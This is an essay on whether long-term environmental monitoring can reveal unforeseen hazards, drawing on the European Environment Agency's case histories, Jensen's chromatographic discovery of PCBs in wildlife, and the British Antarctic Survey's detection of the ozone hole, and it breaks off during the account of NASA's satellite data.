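# Long-term environmental monitoring as the detector of unanticipated hazards

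## What ignorance means, and why monitoring is proposed as an answer

Environmental monitoring is the repeated measurement of air, water, soil, wildlife or human health, by the same method over a long time, to see what changes. Governments pay for most of it to track harms they already know about, such as smoke in a city or nitrate in a river. Its advocates also argue that long records reveal harms no one had thought of. Some famous environmental discoveries seem to support this, since the people who made them were measuring something else.

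That second reason raises a puzzle. People choose what to measure, where and how often based on some idea of what they might find, and they can't base those choices on a hazard no one has imagined.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects fourteen case histories of hazards, from asbestos to mad cow disease. It was edited for the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental information body. The editors wanted to know when the first credible warning came in each case and what anyone did about it. In the chapter that draws the histories together, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, they grant that responding to ignorance can seem impossible, but argue that people could do better than they have. They start by distinguishing three states of knowledge that people usually lump together as "uncertainty".

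### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Risk, in the editors' strict sense, means that the possible outcomes are known and can be given probabilities. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known, but there is no good basis for their probabilities. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to the economist Frank Knight, who made it in 1921.

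The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gives dated examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance in its conclusions. Asbestos since 1965 is an example of risk, because doctors know that the dust causes lung disease and cancers, and roughly how often. Antibiotics in animal feed since 1969 are an example of uncertainty, because scientists could name the danger (bacteria that resist the drugs and infect people) but could not quantify it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, are an example of ignorance before 1974. Hardly anyone had considered that they might damage the ozone layer until chemists proposed a mechanism that year.

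The editors' table lists asbestos twice, once as an example of ignorance before 1959, because no one had yet linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, although doctors had recognised the scarring disease asbestosis decades earlier. Ignorance is therefore specific to a substance, a harm and a date. The dates are also matters of judgement. When David Gee revised the table for the second volume, in the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance* (2013), he moved the start of "risk" for asbestos from 1965 to 1930.

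### What a risk assessment leaves out

A simple risk assessment lists the outcomes that might follow from a technology, gives each a probability $p_i$ and a size of harm $h_i$, and adds up the products:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i h_i$$

An outcome missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so the result is the same as if the assessor had considered that outcome and judged it impossible. Better data will improve the probability estimates for the listed outcomes but will not account for the missing one. Adding an entry called "something else" hardly helps, because no one can say how large that harm would be or which instrument would detect it.

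CFCs did well in this kind of exercise. They were inert under ordinary conditions and less hazardous, by the usual measures, than the substances they replaced. But they caused harm in the stratosphere, which no one had listed as a place to check. Diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters years later. An assessor who listed only effects on the patient would have missed this. The European Environment Agency's editors call it a "virtual certainty" that some factors will lie outside any assessment's scope.

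Ignorance differs from a gap in knowledge, which research can close because somebody can describe what is missing. In Gee's words, "To be uncertain one has to be uncertain about something." Researchers also do not turn to the unknown unprompted. Philippe Grandjean, an environmental health researcher writing in the same volume, counted which chemicals 78 journals had covered between 2000 and 2009. The ten most studied were all metals, counting arsenic as a metal. Lead had 8,926 index entries, while dibromochloropropane, a pesticide that had damaged the sperm of the men who worked with it, had 41. A US review in the 1980s had found that 78% of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data. Strictly speaking, an untested chemical is a gap, since anyone can name the chemical and the test. But if researchers leave even these gaps open, more papers on lead are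 unlikely to lead them to hazards that nobody can yet describe.

### Ignorance in an office and ignorance everywhere

The editors add a distinction, important for monitoring, between institutional ignorance, where someone in society knows but the decision-makers do not, and societal ignorance, where no one knows.

Mad cow disease (BSE) involved both kinds of ignorance. Before vets identified the new cattle disease in 1986, no one could have warned of it. Afterwards, Britain's agriculture ministry knew about it but took some 17 months from its first alert to tell the Department of Health. The petrol additive MTBE, which replaced lead, is a purer case of institutional ignorance. Information was available that MTBE lingers in groundwater and makes the water taste and smell bad, but the specialists who introduced it worked on engines, combustion and air pollution, and essentially disregarded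 this information.

The editors recommend better communication to address institutional ignorance, where one ministry lacks knowledge that another already has. They recommend research and more diverse and adaptable technologies for societal ignorance, where no one has the knowledge. Additional measurements can help with societal ignorance but add little when the ignorance is institutional, as the editors find it is in most of their case histories.

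### Two lessons and their reservations

The first of the editors' twelve lessons is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as to risk and uncertainty, when judging a technology. The second is to provide adequate long-term monitoring of the environment and health, and research into early warnings.

Besides monitoring, they propose treating some properties of a chemical as warnings in themselves. If a substance is new to nature, breaks down slowly and spreads everywhere, any harm it does will take many years to undo. They also want several technologies to compete for the same job, so that an unexpected hazard from any one of them does limited damage. Stirling, one of the editors, wants advisers to ask how reversible a path is and how easily industry could leave it. These measures are meant to limit the harm from a hazard even if no one has found it, whereas monitoring is meant to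 reveal it sooner.

The evidence for the second lesson is weaker than it looks, at least as evidence about ignorance. The editors' main examples are asbestos, benzene and PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, long-lived industrial chemicals). Signs of harm from all three began to accumulate in the nineteenth century, but for decades no one monitored them systematically. Between 1898 and the 1920s, people issued clear warnings about asbestos and recommended studies of workers' deaths, using methods that were already available. During the BSE crisis, the British government kept citing an absence of evidence that no one was trying to collect. These were serious failures, but in each case somebody already suspected the hazard and the authorities did not follow up. The examples therefore support targeted work under uncertainty, but they offer little guidance on how to find a hazard that no one suspects.

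The Antarctic ozone hole is the chapter's best-known example of a long record producing a shock. The editors admit that its discovery was "essentially serendipitous", the result of general research for another purpose, and "hardly a reassuring reflection on the status of deliberate monitoring".

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concedes that critics can dismiss general monitoring as too expensive and unfocused. It replies that well-planned monitoring is essential and that someone needs to consider how to make it give timely alerts, but it doesn't explain how to do so. It also warns that a marine survey built on a few ship trips may have no prospect of telling harm from natural variation, in which case the money is wasted. More research can also add to the confusion. Around the Great Lakes of North America, intensive study of crashing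 bird populations kept raising new questions about the cause. The closing chapter of the second volume (2013) suggests what to watch, recommending "surprise sensitive" subjects such as bees, amphibians and foetuses. That narrows the search without requiring a hypothesis, although it assumes that the next surprise will show up in the same sorts of creature as earlier ones.

### Three routes to an unexpected finding

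The popular lesson that broad monitoring finds hazards no one foresaw conflates three things that differ in what they cost and what they need.

Suppose a river authority wants to know whether a new sewage works has lowered nitrate downstream, and a chemist fills a bottle every week above and below the outfall. This is targeted monitoring, which is designed in advance to answer a stated question or distinguish between stated hypotheses. If the authority instead counts every kind of insect, snail and fish at fifty sites each year, and runs a long list of chemical tests without suspecting anything in particular, it is doing open-ended monitoring, which ecologists call surveillance monitoring. An unforeseen decline in one kind of snail would be the sort of finding the popular lesson leads people to expect.

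Targeted work can lead to an incidental discovery, a finding made while looking for something else. The chemist on the nitrate job, for example, might investigate a signal in the readings that nitrate cannot explain. Chemists found PCBs in wildlife this way while testing for the insecticide DDT. Samples from targeted work can also become a reused record, which is a data series or sample collection kept for one purpose that later answers another question. This would happen if the authority kept the chemist's bottles and another laboratory tested them twenty years later for a drug residue that worried nobody when they were filled.

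Open-ended monitoring needs breadth and funding that continues through years when it finds nothing. Incidental discovery mainly requires an analyst with the skill and time to pursue an odd reading that is not part of the job. Reusing stored samples requires careful labels and someone to keep paying for storage after work on the original question ends. Success by one route is therefore weak evidence for funding another, which people often overlook when they cite the famous discoveries in support of open-ended monitoring.

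However it is reached, a finding usually depends on a baseline, a record of conditions before the change. Without water samples from the weeks before the sewage works opened, the authority could not tell whether the river had become cleaner or had always been clean. The European Environment Agency's chapter quotes specialists on tributyltin, a poison in ship paint, who complain that people often underrate baseline studies despite their value in detecting harmful trends early.

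A baseline helps most with detection, or noticing that something has changed. A record can be excellent for detection and still useless for attribution, which means establishing the cause. A falling snail count, for example, shows where and when snails declined but not why. The editors describe a related asymmetry in what happens when researchers widen a search. Most of their histories start from a known agent, such as asbestos, and examine what harm it might do, so a wider search finds more possible harms. The Great Lakes researchers started from sick birds and looked for the cause, so a wider search added possible causes and weakened the case for each. Counts of wildlife or illness tend to put investigators in the same position as the Great Lakes researchers, with an effect whose cause they have to find.

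### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for open-ended monitoring as an answer to ignorance has five premises:

1. Some hazards cannot be foreseen.
2. Those hazards leave traces that someone could measure.
3. Broad records catch the traces.
4. They catch them early enough to matter.
5. Someone then acts.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If we assume that the first holds and, for illustration, that 80% of unforeseen hazards get past each of the other four, only about 41% get past them all, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

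Few people would deny the first premise in general, but it is easy to apply too widely. A hazard that no one foresaw may still have been foreseeable. In the 1960s Britain's Swann Committee anticipated many of the later problems with antibiotics on farms, and enough was known at the outset about the persistence of PCBs and CFCs to serve as a warning.

DES complicates the next two because the cancer left a trace, but an observant clinician caught it without any monitoring programme. Gee groups DES with two other chemical hazards for which four to seven cases were enough to bring prompt regulation. The cancer was so rare that a handful of patients stood out. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer instead, no single doctor would have noticed. A broad health register might have, depending on its size and how much the rate normally varies.

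The preface to Harremoës and colleagues' volume notes that mesothelioma and the skin cancers that follow ozone loss appear so long after exposure that decades of further cases are already on the way when the first ones arrive. Monitoring disease therefore detects such hazards late. Measuring the substance itself would give an earlier warning, but only if someone knows which substance to measure.

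The last premise may be the weakest. The same preface suggests that a lack of political will did more damage in these histories than a lack of trusted information. In its 2013 introduction, the European Environment Agency writes that in most of the cases in both volumes, warnings existed but no preventive action followed. Because the editors were looking for late lessons, their tally cannot show how often warnings are ignored in general, but it does show that good evidence can go unused for a long time. For example, Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were causing serious ecological damage, but the United Kingdom did not acknowledge the scientific case for a causal link until 1985.

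## How PCBs were found during analyses for DDT

The discovery of PCBs in wildlife is a good test of these premises because the chemist who made it, Sören Jensen of Stockholm University, published an account of how he did it, *The PCB Story*, in *Ambio* in 1972. By his account, he took a commission in 1964 to measure chlorinated pesticides, the group that includes DDT, and found something else in the samples.

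PCBs are industrial chemicals, not pesticides. Commercial production began in 1929, mainly to supply insulating fluid for transformers and capacitors, and PCBs were later used in paints, sealants, hydraulic fluids and carbonless copy paper. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* puts total production up to 1988, outside China and the Soviet Union, at about 1.5 million tonnes. Hardly any of it was intended for use in the open countryside, and nobody was testing wildlife for PCBs.

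### Peaks that matched no pesticide

Chemists measured DDT with a gas chromatograph. They extracted the fat-soluble substances from a sample, cleaned up the extract and injected a tiny drop into a stream of gas, which carried the vapour through a heated tube packed with coated grains. Some substances cling to the coating longer than others, so they leave the tube at different times. A detector at the far end drove a pen over a moving strip of paper, called a chromatogram, and each substance the detector registered left a peak. The height of a peak indicates the amount of the substance. The time it takes to appear suggests the substance's identity, if the chemist has run a pure sample of the suspected substance under the same conditions.

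Chemists usually looked for DDT with an electron capture detector. It holds a small radioactive source that knocks electrons loose from the gas, which keeps a weak current flowing. Molecules that contain chlorine tend to pick up electrons, so the current drops when they pass through, and the pen records a peak. The detector can find a trace of DDT in an extract full of ordinary fats, but it also responds to other chlorinated substances, including ones the chemist has never thought of, and only the timing of the peaks distinguishes them.

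Jensen's chromatograms showed up to 14 peaks that he could not match to any pesticide. Other chemists had seen such peaks and attributed them to impurities, though some suspected a problem. Reynolds (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that his laboratory in Ontario, which had tested wildlife for the Canadian Wildlife Service since 1964, kept getting unidentified peaks, especially in samples from birds of prey. Laboratories in Europe and the United States were getting them too. His staff knew something was wrong because some of their readings were higher than those from a second method. But they had no mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs molecules, so they could only record the peaks.

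### What Jensen ruled out

Jensen first considered whether the substances were natural. If they formed naturally in fish or lakes, pike should contain them wherever they lived. He ruled this out by comparing pike from the south of Sweden to the north. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) puts the number of pike at about 200.

Mercury compounds were another candidate. Swedish farmers treated seed grain with them, and pheasants ate the grain. If mercury was responsible, pheasants should have shown the peaks clearly, but they did not.

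The substances might still have come from DDT or a related pesticide, perhaps as breakdown products. To test this, Jensen needed animals from before the pesticides were used, and he got them from the Swedish Museum of Natural History, which had eagles going back to 1880. He found the substances in feathers from as early as 1942, before anyone in Sweden used chlorinated pesticides. Older feathers did not contain them. If the museum's cabinets or Jensen's laboratory had contaminated the feathers, the older ones would probably have shown the same peaks.

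The year is less certain than the story suggests. In December 1966 New Scientist dated the first eagle with PCBs to 1944, and a 1969 paper by Reynolds repeats that date. The difference matters because DDT was coming into wide use around that time.

Jensen also treated the unknown substances with strong acid and strong alkali. Alkali turns DDT into another compound, and a mixture of concentrated nitric and sulphuric acid changes it so much that its peak disappears from the usual place. Neither treatment changed the unknowns. They also reached higher levels in fish-eating eagles than in fish from the same waters, which suggested that animals could not easily break them down either.

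### From four masses to a name

The mass spectrometer gave Jensen masses of 324, 358, 392 and 426, in units where a hydrogen atom weighs 1. Each is 34 more than the one before. A chlorine atom weighs 35, so replacing one hydrogen in a molecule with one chlorine adds $35 - 1 = 34$. The four masses therefore look like those of molecules with the same carbon skeleton but different numbers of chlorine atoms.

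To find the skeleton, one has to know how many chlorines to take off. Natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing 35 and 37, roughly three to one, so a chlorinated molecule gives a cluster of signals two units apart, and the pattern of heights depends on the number of chlorines. The heaviest of the four had eight. Removing them and putting eight hydrogens back gives

$$426 - (8 \times 35) + (8 \times 1) = 154$$

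which is the mass of biphenyl, two joined rings of six carbon atoms with ten hydrogens around them ($12 \times 12 + 10 = 154$). The lightest molecule leads to the same place, since $324 - (5 \times 35) + (5 \times 1) = 154$. The series as a whole is $154 + 34n$, with $n$ running from five to eight. DDT, at 352, does not fit it, and neither does its main breakdown product DDE, at 316.

A molecular weight of 154 isn't quite enough to identify the hydrocarbon as biphenyl, because at least one other hydrocarbon, acenaphthene, has the same weight. Biphenyl was favoured because industry already sold chlorinated biphenyls in bulk, as mixtures with varying numbers of chlorines.

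Martin (2021), in *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants*, credits the discovery to new, sensitive instruments that combined a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. He adds that Jensen lost time because he could not get pure standards for comparison and because his blanks (test runs with no sample) gave high readings.

The European Environment Agency's chapter on PCBs dates Jensen's first detection of the unknown molecules to 1966 and his identification of them to two years later. That can't be right, because *New Scientist* named the chemicals in December 1966. His two years of work began in 1964.

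### A colleague's doubts

Reynolds heard about the result at a meeting in Scotland in 1966 but was still not convinced two years later. In *Polychlorobiphenyls (PCB's) and their Interference with Pesticide Residue Analysis*, a 1968 conference paper published in 1969, he argued that the peaks might come from breakdown products of DDT that had joined into larger molecules. His reasons were that the peaks usually appeared only in samples with a lot of DDT, and that Jensen's first positive eagle dated from 1944, about when DDT use took off, although PCBs had been in wide use since 1930.

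Neither reason is strong in hindsight. DDT and PCBs both dissolve in fat and build up in predators, so an eagle with a lot of one is likely to have a lot of the other, whatever their sources. A gap of a decade or more between the first factories and the first positive feather is also unsurprising if the chemicals had to leak out and accumulate before Jensen's method could detect them. But the feathers alone were not enough to refute Reynolds. They came from only a handful of old birds, the first positive date differs by two years between accounts, and the two chemicals spread in the same decades. The masses are much better evidence for telling the chemicals apart.

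In his 1969 paper, Reynolds wrote that nobody had confirmed PCBs in wildlife by any method except chromatography, yet in 1980 he remembered Jensen announcing the mass spectrometer result at the Scottish meeting. Perhaps in 1969 he was counting only published evidence. For Jensen's work, the 1969 paper cites only the *New Scientist* item and a private communication.

Reynolds also wondered how such stable industrial fluids got into animals. He thought the most likely explanation was that pesticide makers were adding PCBs to their products, because a bulletin from Monsanto, the American manufacturer, advertised that PCBs made insecticides last longer. One test had found that they made lindane last ten times as long. He also thought factories might flush PCBs into rivers and lakes with their waste, or that burning waste might release them into the air. He did not establish whether any company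 added PCBs to pesticides. Some apparently did, but PCBs also escaped through leaks, dumped waste and fires.

### DDT readings that were partly PCBs

The unidentified peaks interfered with pesticide measurements. When Reynolds ran a commercial PCB mixture through his instrument, he found that every commonly reported pesticide had a PCB peak in the same position. A laboratory that identified compounds by timing alone would report the combined amount as pesticide.

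Reynolds gives an example from his own laboratory. A sample of animal fat appeared to contain 1.42 parts per million of DDE, 2.60 of DDT and 5.61 of DDD, a third member of the DDT family. The DDD figure looked too high, because animals turn DDT mostly into DDE, and any DDD they make usually forms in the liver. So the staff tried a second method, which separates substances into spots as they move up a coated plate. The plate showed no DDD spot, but it had a spot elsewhere. When the staff scraped that spot off and put it through the gas chromatograph, it gave a peak exactly where DDD should be. Reynolds thought the substance could be a PCB but had not identified it. If all the apparent DDD was false, the error made up 58% of the sample's DDT-family total.

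To separate PCBs from pesticides, he poured the extract through a column of Florisil, an absorbent powder, and washed it with the solvent hexane. Nearly all the PCBs came out, and most pesticides stayed behind for a later wash. But 97.5% of the DDE, the most common residue of DDT, came out with the PCBs, so the method could not cleanly separate the two.

Early DDT readings may include some PCB, and anyone reusing old monitoring data cannot work out how much from the tabulated figures alone. If the laboratory kept the original chromatogram, a chemist could examine its pattern of peaks. If it kept some of the sample, analysing that would be better.

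### A known poison in unknown places

The case only partly fits the strict definition of ignorance, because people had known for decades that PCBs could be poisonous. In 1936 doctors described acne-like eruptions in men who made PCBs. That same year workers fell ill at the Halowax Corporation in New York, which used PCBs and related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes. Three died, and autopsies on two found severe liver damage. Halowax brought in Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, whose test rats also developed liver damage. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, he presented his results in 1937 at a meeting that included Monsanto, General Electric and the US Public Health Service, and Halowax's president closed the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workers.

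Drinker's published findings were available to specialists in occupational medicine but hardly reached policy-makers. The mixed exposure at Halowax made it hard to say how much of the harm came from PCBs. Some histories date knowledge of the harm too early. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* dates the skin disease chloracne in PCB workers to 1899, but those cases came from other work with chlorinated chemicals, thirty years before there was a PCB industry.

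Ignorance of PCBs' toxicity was therefore mostly institutional, since manufacturers and some doctors knew about it. The spread of PCBs is a better example of societal ignorance. The 1966 report recorded PCBs in fish throughout Sweden, in seals off Scotland, in the air over London and Hamburg, and in the hair of Jensen, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. Jensen concluded that the baby had got them from her mother's milk.

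Nobody could tell what such small doses would do. Studies of possible effects on children's development appeared only in the 1980s. One followed children whose mothers had eaten a lot of fish from Lake Michigan. At age 11, those with the highest exposure before birth had lower IQ scores and were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A factory doctor in 1937 had no reason to look for such effects, so some of the toxicity was unknown as well.

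### Restrictions, and what remains

Monsanto responded to the reports by publicly disputing that anyone knew the source of the residues. In an internal plan of 1969, the company admitted that contamination affected the whole United States, Canada and parts of Europe, but rejected ending production because profits would cease and "liability [would] soar". Scientific doubt such as Reynolds's was still respectable at the time, which made Monsanto's public position easier to maintain.

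Stockholm University's *In Memoriam* (2023) for Jensen credits his discovery with leading to a Swedish ban in 1972. According to the European Environment Agency's chronology, Sweden banned "open" uses that year, such as paints, plastics and sealants, then restricted sealed equipment in stages, reaching old equipment in 1995. Governments were also under pressure because some 1,800 people in Japan had fallen ill in 1968 after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs. This was the first well-publicised case of PCBs harming the public.

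In 1973 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told its members to end new open uses of PCBs. The US Congress singled out PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and American production stopped in 1979, a year after British production. Factories in eastern Europe kept making them until the mid-1980s. By 1987 the OECD had concluded that its restrictions had not clearly reduced environmental levels, and it called for an end to manufacture and sale by 1989. A worldwide treaty, the Stockholm Convention, followed in 2001 and came into force in 2004, 38 years after Jensen's announcement.

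The results are mixed. Around the Great Lakes, PCBs in the air fell by 3–10% a year between 1990 and 2003, a total drop of between a third and three-quarters. In 2003, German infants took in a tenth to a fifth as much PCB and related pollutants from breast milk as in 1985. Results have been worse in the Arctic. *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology* quotes a finding that East Greenland polar bears had as much PCB in their blubber in 2013 as in 1983, and adds that authorities had assumed for more than 20 years that no significant emissions were left.

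Under the Stockholm Convention, countries are supposed to have disposed of their PCBs by 2028. *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air* reports that they had eliminated 3 million tonnes of PCB products by 2015 and that about 80% remained. (These tonnages must include contaminated oil and equipment, since they far exceed the amount of PCBs ever made.) In Coulter (2025), which is about dolphins in the Australian state of Victoria, the environmental scientist Chantel Foord says that PCBs and DDT are still a problem half a century after the first bans because they don't break down, which also made them so useful.

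### Which route led to the discovery

Jensen discovered PCBs incidentally, during a targeted monitoring programme. The museum feathers were a reused record, but they only supported the discovery. He had already seen the peaks when he went to the museum with a definite question, and he would have found nothing in the collection had he not known what to test for.

Luck played only a limited part, because PCBs resemble DDT closely enough that everything Jensen had set up for DDT also worked for PCBs, from the choice of fish and eagles to the extraction of fat and the detector. If the unknown pollutant had dissolved in water instead of fat, he would probably have thrown it away while cleaning up the sample. If it had not captured electrons, it would have passed through the detector without leaving a peak. Targeted analyses like these have a fair chance of finding chemical relatives of their target,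 but a much poorer chance of finding anything else.

Discovering PCBs also required someone to follow up the peaks. The Ontario laboratory had a steady contract, a similar detector and the same peaks from the same year, so more samples would not have helped it much. It needed a mass spectrometer. Jensen had access to one, and he spent two years on a question outside his commission. An agency that wants more such discoveries has reason to fund analysts' spare time and good instruments before more sampling sites.

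More than fifty years after Jensen began his work, chance still played a part in PCB research. Martin describes how his group was looking for fluorinated pollutants in polar bears when it found major PCB breakdown products that no one had recognised.

In 1972 Jensen drew a more ambitious lesson, urging authorities to fund "an unbiased search for pollutants at an early stage" and suggesting sewage sludge as a place to look. His case supports this only indirectly, by showing how late a chance discovery can come. PCBs had been in Swedish eagles for at least 22 years before anyone identified them. Nobody was running a systematic search during that time, so it is unknown whether one would have found them sooner.

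## How the Antarctic ozone hole was found, and what happened to the satellite readings

Jensen found PCBs because they left extra peaks on charts he was reading for DDT, but the Antarctic ozone hole appeared in a long series of measurements of ozone itself, which British scientists had started in 1956 to study how air moves. The hole is also the standard example of a computer discarding evidence, though dates and letters since published by the scientists involved show that parts of that story are wrong. In the familiar version, a NASA satellite recorded the hole for years while software threw the readings away because they were too low to believe.

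### Ozone over Halley

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies between 10 and 35 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the total amount above a place in Dobson units (DU). One unit is enough ozone to form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at 0°C and sea-level pressure, so a typical 300 DU would make a layer three millimetres thick.

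The unit takes its name from G. M. B. Dobson, who designed the instrument that ground stations have used since the 1930s. The Dobson spectrophotometer compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Leaving aside the light that air scatters,

$$\ln\frac{I_2}{I_1} - \ln\frac{J_2}{J_1} = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,\mu X$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the intensities of the strongly and weakly absorbed light at the ground, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the same intensities above the atmosphere. The two $\alpha$ terms measure how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength. The sun's height gives $\mu$, the length of the light's path through the ozone relative to a vertical path (about 2 when the sun is 30° above the horizon). That leaves $X$, the amount of ozone overhead, as the only unknown. A fault that dims both wavelengths equally cancels out.

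The $J$ terms come from calibration and can be wrong. Joseph Farman ran the ozone work at the British Antarctic Survey, the national polar research body. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (Farman, 1977), he found that the British instruments had used inconsistent $J$ values, and he recalculated the whole series.

Halley is a British station on a floating ice shelf at 76° south. Observers began measuring ozone there in 1956, for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. They wanted to improve weather forecasts and check theories of how the atmosphere circulates. Ozone drifts with the air, so measuring it helps to trace the air's movement.

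Dobson expected ozone at Halley to follow the same yearly cycle as at Spitsbergen in the Arctic, six months out of step, which would have put October at about 450 DU. In the first spring, the telegrams from Halley gave about 300 DU. The British Antarctic Survey quotes Dobson's recollection that he and his colleagues suspected the observer had made a large mistake or the instrument was faulty. They accepted the figures a year later, when the same thing happened again. The ring of winds that encloses the polar air in winter lasts longer in the south than in the north, and ozone stays low until the ring breaks up in November.

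October ozone at Halley was normally about 300 DU until the mid-1970s, and by 1996 it had fallen to 149 DU. These readings refute later claims that Dobson discovered the ozone hole in 1956, before CFCs could have caused it.

### Where the theory said to look

Ozone loss from CFCs was already a recognized hazard when the hole was found. In 1975 the US Congress told NASA to study and monitor the upper atmosphere, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants (Lambright, 2005, *NASA and the Environment*). But scientists had expected a much smaller loss, in a different part of the atmosphere.

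Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite data at the time, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that most scientists believed the first losses would appear near 40 kilometres up, as theory predicted. Ozone varies little from natural causes at that height. Little of the ozone is that high, so the total overhead would hardly change. The predicted global loss was about 1% a decade, or 3 Dobson units out of 300. Instruments can drift by more than that, and scientists did not expect to see the change for at least ten years.

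These predictions came from simple models. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, complained that people often treated results from one-dimensional models for 30° north as global estimates by default. Such models treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column, and a column at 30° north, the latitude of Cairo, has none of the cold, isolated air of an Antarctic winter.

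The search for a tiny global trend turned up one candidate. In 1981 the NASA researcher Donald Heath told the US Environmental Protection Agency that satellite readings showed a 1% global loss of ozone. The agency called this "mildly suggestive", and Heath did not pursue it further. The loss was roughly what the theory predicted, but so small that it was hard to distinguish from instrument error.

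The British group looked for ozone loss in late summer and autumn. Farman and a colleague, Richard Hamilton, had worked out that ozone at Halley varied least in those seasons, so a slow trend should show up then first. That was sensible if CFCs removed a little ozone all year round, but the losses were in spring, which the group had set aside as too variable.

### The October graph

Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 with a physics degree and no background in meteorology. One of his jobs was to clear a backlog of handwritten ozone readings, which happened to cover the years when ozone began to decline. In his essay for the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, he recalls that observers made up to a dozen readings a day and that each took about ten minutes to convert with log tables and a slide rule. He wrote computer programs to do the conversions.

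His first comparison was meant to calm people down. The survey was planning an open day, and newspapers were reporting fears that spray cans or Concorde's exhaust would damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely, so he set that year's readings beside those from a decade or more earlier, expecting them to match. The October values were lower. (He has dated the open day variously to the late 1970s and to 1983.)

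A single low year did not convince Farman. Shanklin told Norton (1999), in the American Institute of Physics interview *Jon Shanklin*, that Farman thought October readings unreliable because the date of the spring warming changed from year to year, and ozone rose or fell with it. The following October was also low, but Farman was still not convinced. Shanklin kept working back through the sheets until he could plot the lowest spring values for the whole period, which showed a steady fall. He gave his colleagues a draft paper in November 1984.

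By then the group had good reason to trust the instrument. In early 1982 Shanklin had taken a new Dobson spectrophotometer to Halley and run it beside the old one for a fortnight, and their readings agreed. Regular tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal fault. The observers changed every two years, so one person's bad habits could not explain a decline that lasted much longer. It was also hard to think of a fault that would appear each October and disappear by March.

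Farman added a chemical explanation involving CFCs, Brian Gardiner checked the data, and *Nature* published the paper in May 1985. A year later, *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, described a smooth fall in ozone at Halley that began in about 1975, occurred only in spring, and reached about 30%. Theory had allowed for a fall of about 1% over the same period.

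The paper's best-known graph plots October ozone alongside CFC concentrations. The group inverted the CFC axis and chose its scale so that the two lines matched, which Shanklin told Norton they probably should not have done. Almost any steady rise can be made to match a steady fall this way, so the graph is good evidence that ozone had dropped but weak evidence that CFCs were the cause. Other scientists proposed changes in air movement or in the sun's activity. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 established that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. The chlorine reactions take place on clouds that form below about −78°C in the polar winter, and destroy ozone when the sun returns.

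### Twenty-one standard profiles

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since late 1978, so people asked why a few men with a ground instrument had found the hole first. The explanation that spread was that the software had rejected the low readings as errors, and that NASA scientists went back to them only after the *Nature* paper. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, treats the episode as an "almost missed" clue.

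The software did set low readings aside, because of how a satellite measures ozone. Its instrument records ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back to space. Many different distributions of ozone by height could produce nearly the same signal, so the calculation has no stable answer unless it starts from a plausible one. The programmers built 21 such distributions, called standard profiles, from balloon, rocket and ground measurements. Their total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 DU. If a reading fell far outside that range, the software had no suitable profile to compare it with and flagged it.

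The limits therefore marked where the method stopped working, not a programmer's decision that low ozone was impossible. But the effect was similar, because the profiles were based on past observations of the atmosphere, and an ozone layer in a new state would fall outside them.

The repair was simple. The team made extra profiles by extending the trend between the two lowest ones. If $P_{200}$ and $P_{250}$ are the standard profiles for 200 and 250 DU, the profile for a lower total $x$ is

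$$P_x = P_{200} + \frac{x-200}{50}\,(P_{250}-P_{200})$$

For 150 DU, this gives $2P_{200} - P_{250}$. Balloon measurements later showed that ozone in the hole was distributed differently at low altitudes, but Bhartia and McPeters found that this difference had caused only small errors in the first maps.

### What NASA knew in 1984

According to Bhartia and McPeters, the satellite's ultraviolet instruments deteriorated within a year of launch. An expert panel judged them unfit to track the small changes the models predicted. In about 1983, the team found a way to improve the record of total ozone, but slow computers kept them nearly nine months behind, so they did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984.

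The software then rejected a large share of the data over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The satellite was well past its design life of one year, so they suspected a fault, but soon ruled that out. Next they looked for a ground measurement. The World Ozone and Ultraviolet Radiation Data Center in Canada published readings from a trusted American station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone, about twice what the satellite had measured.

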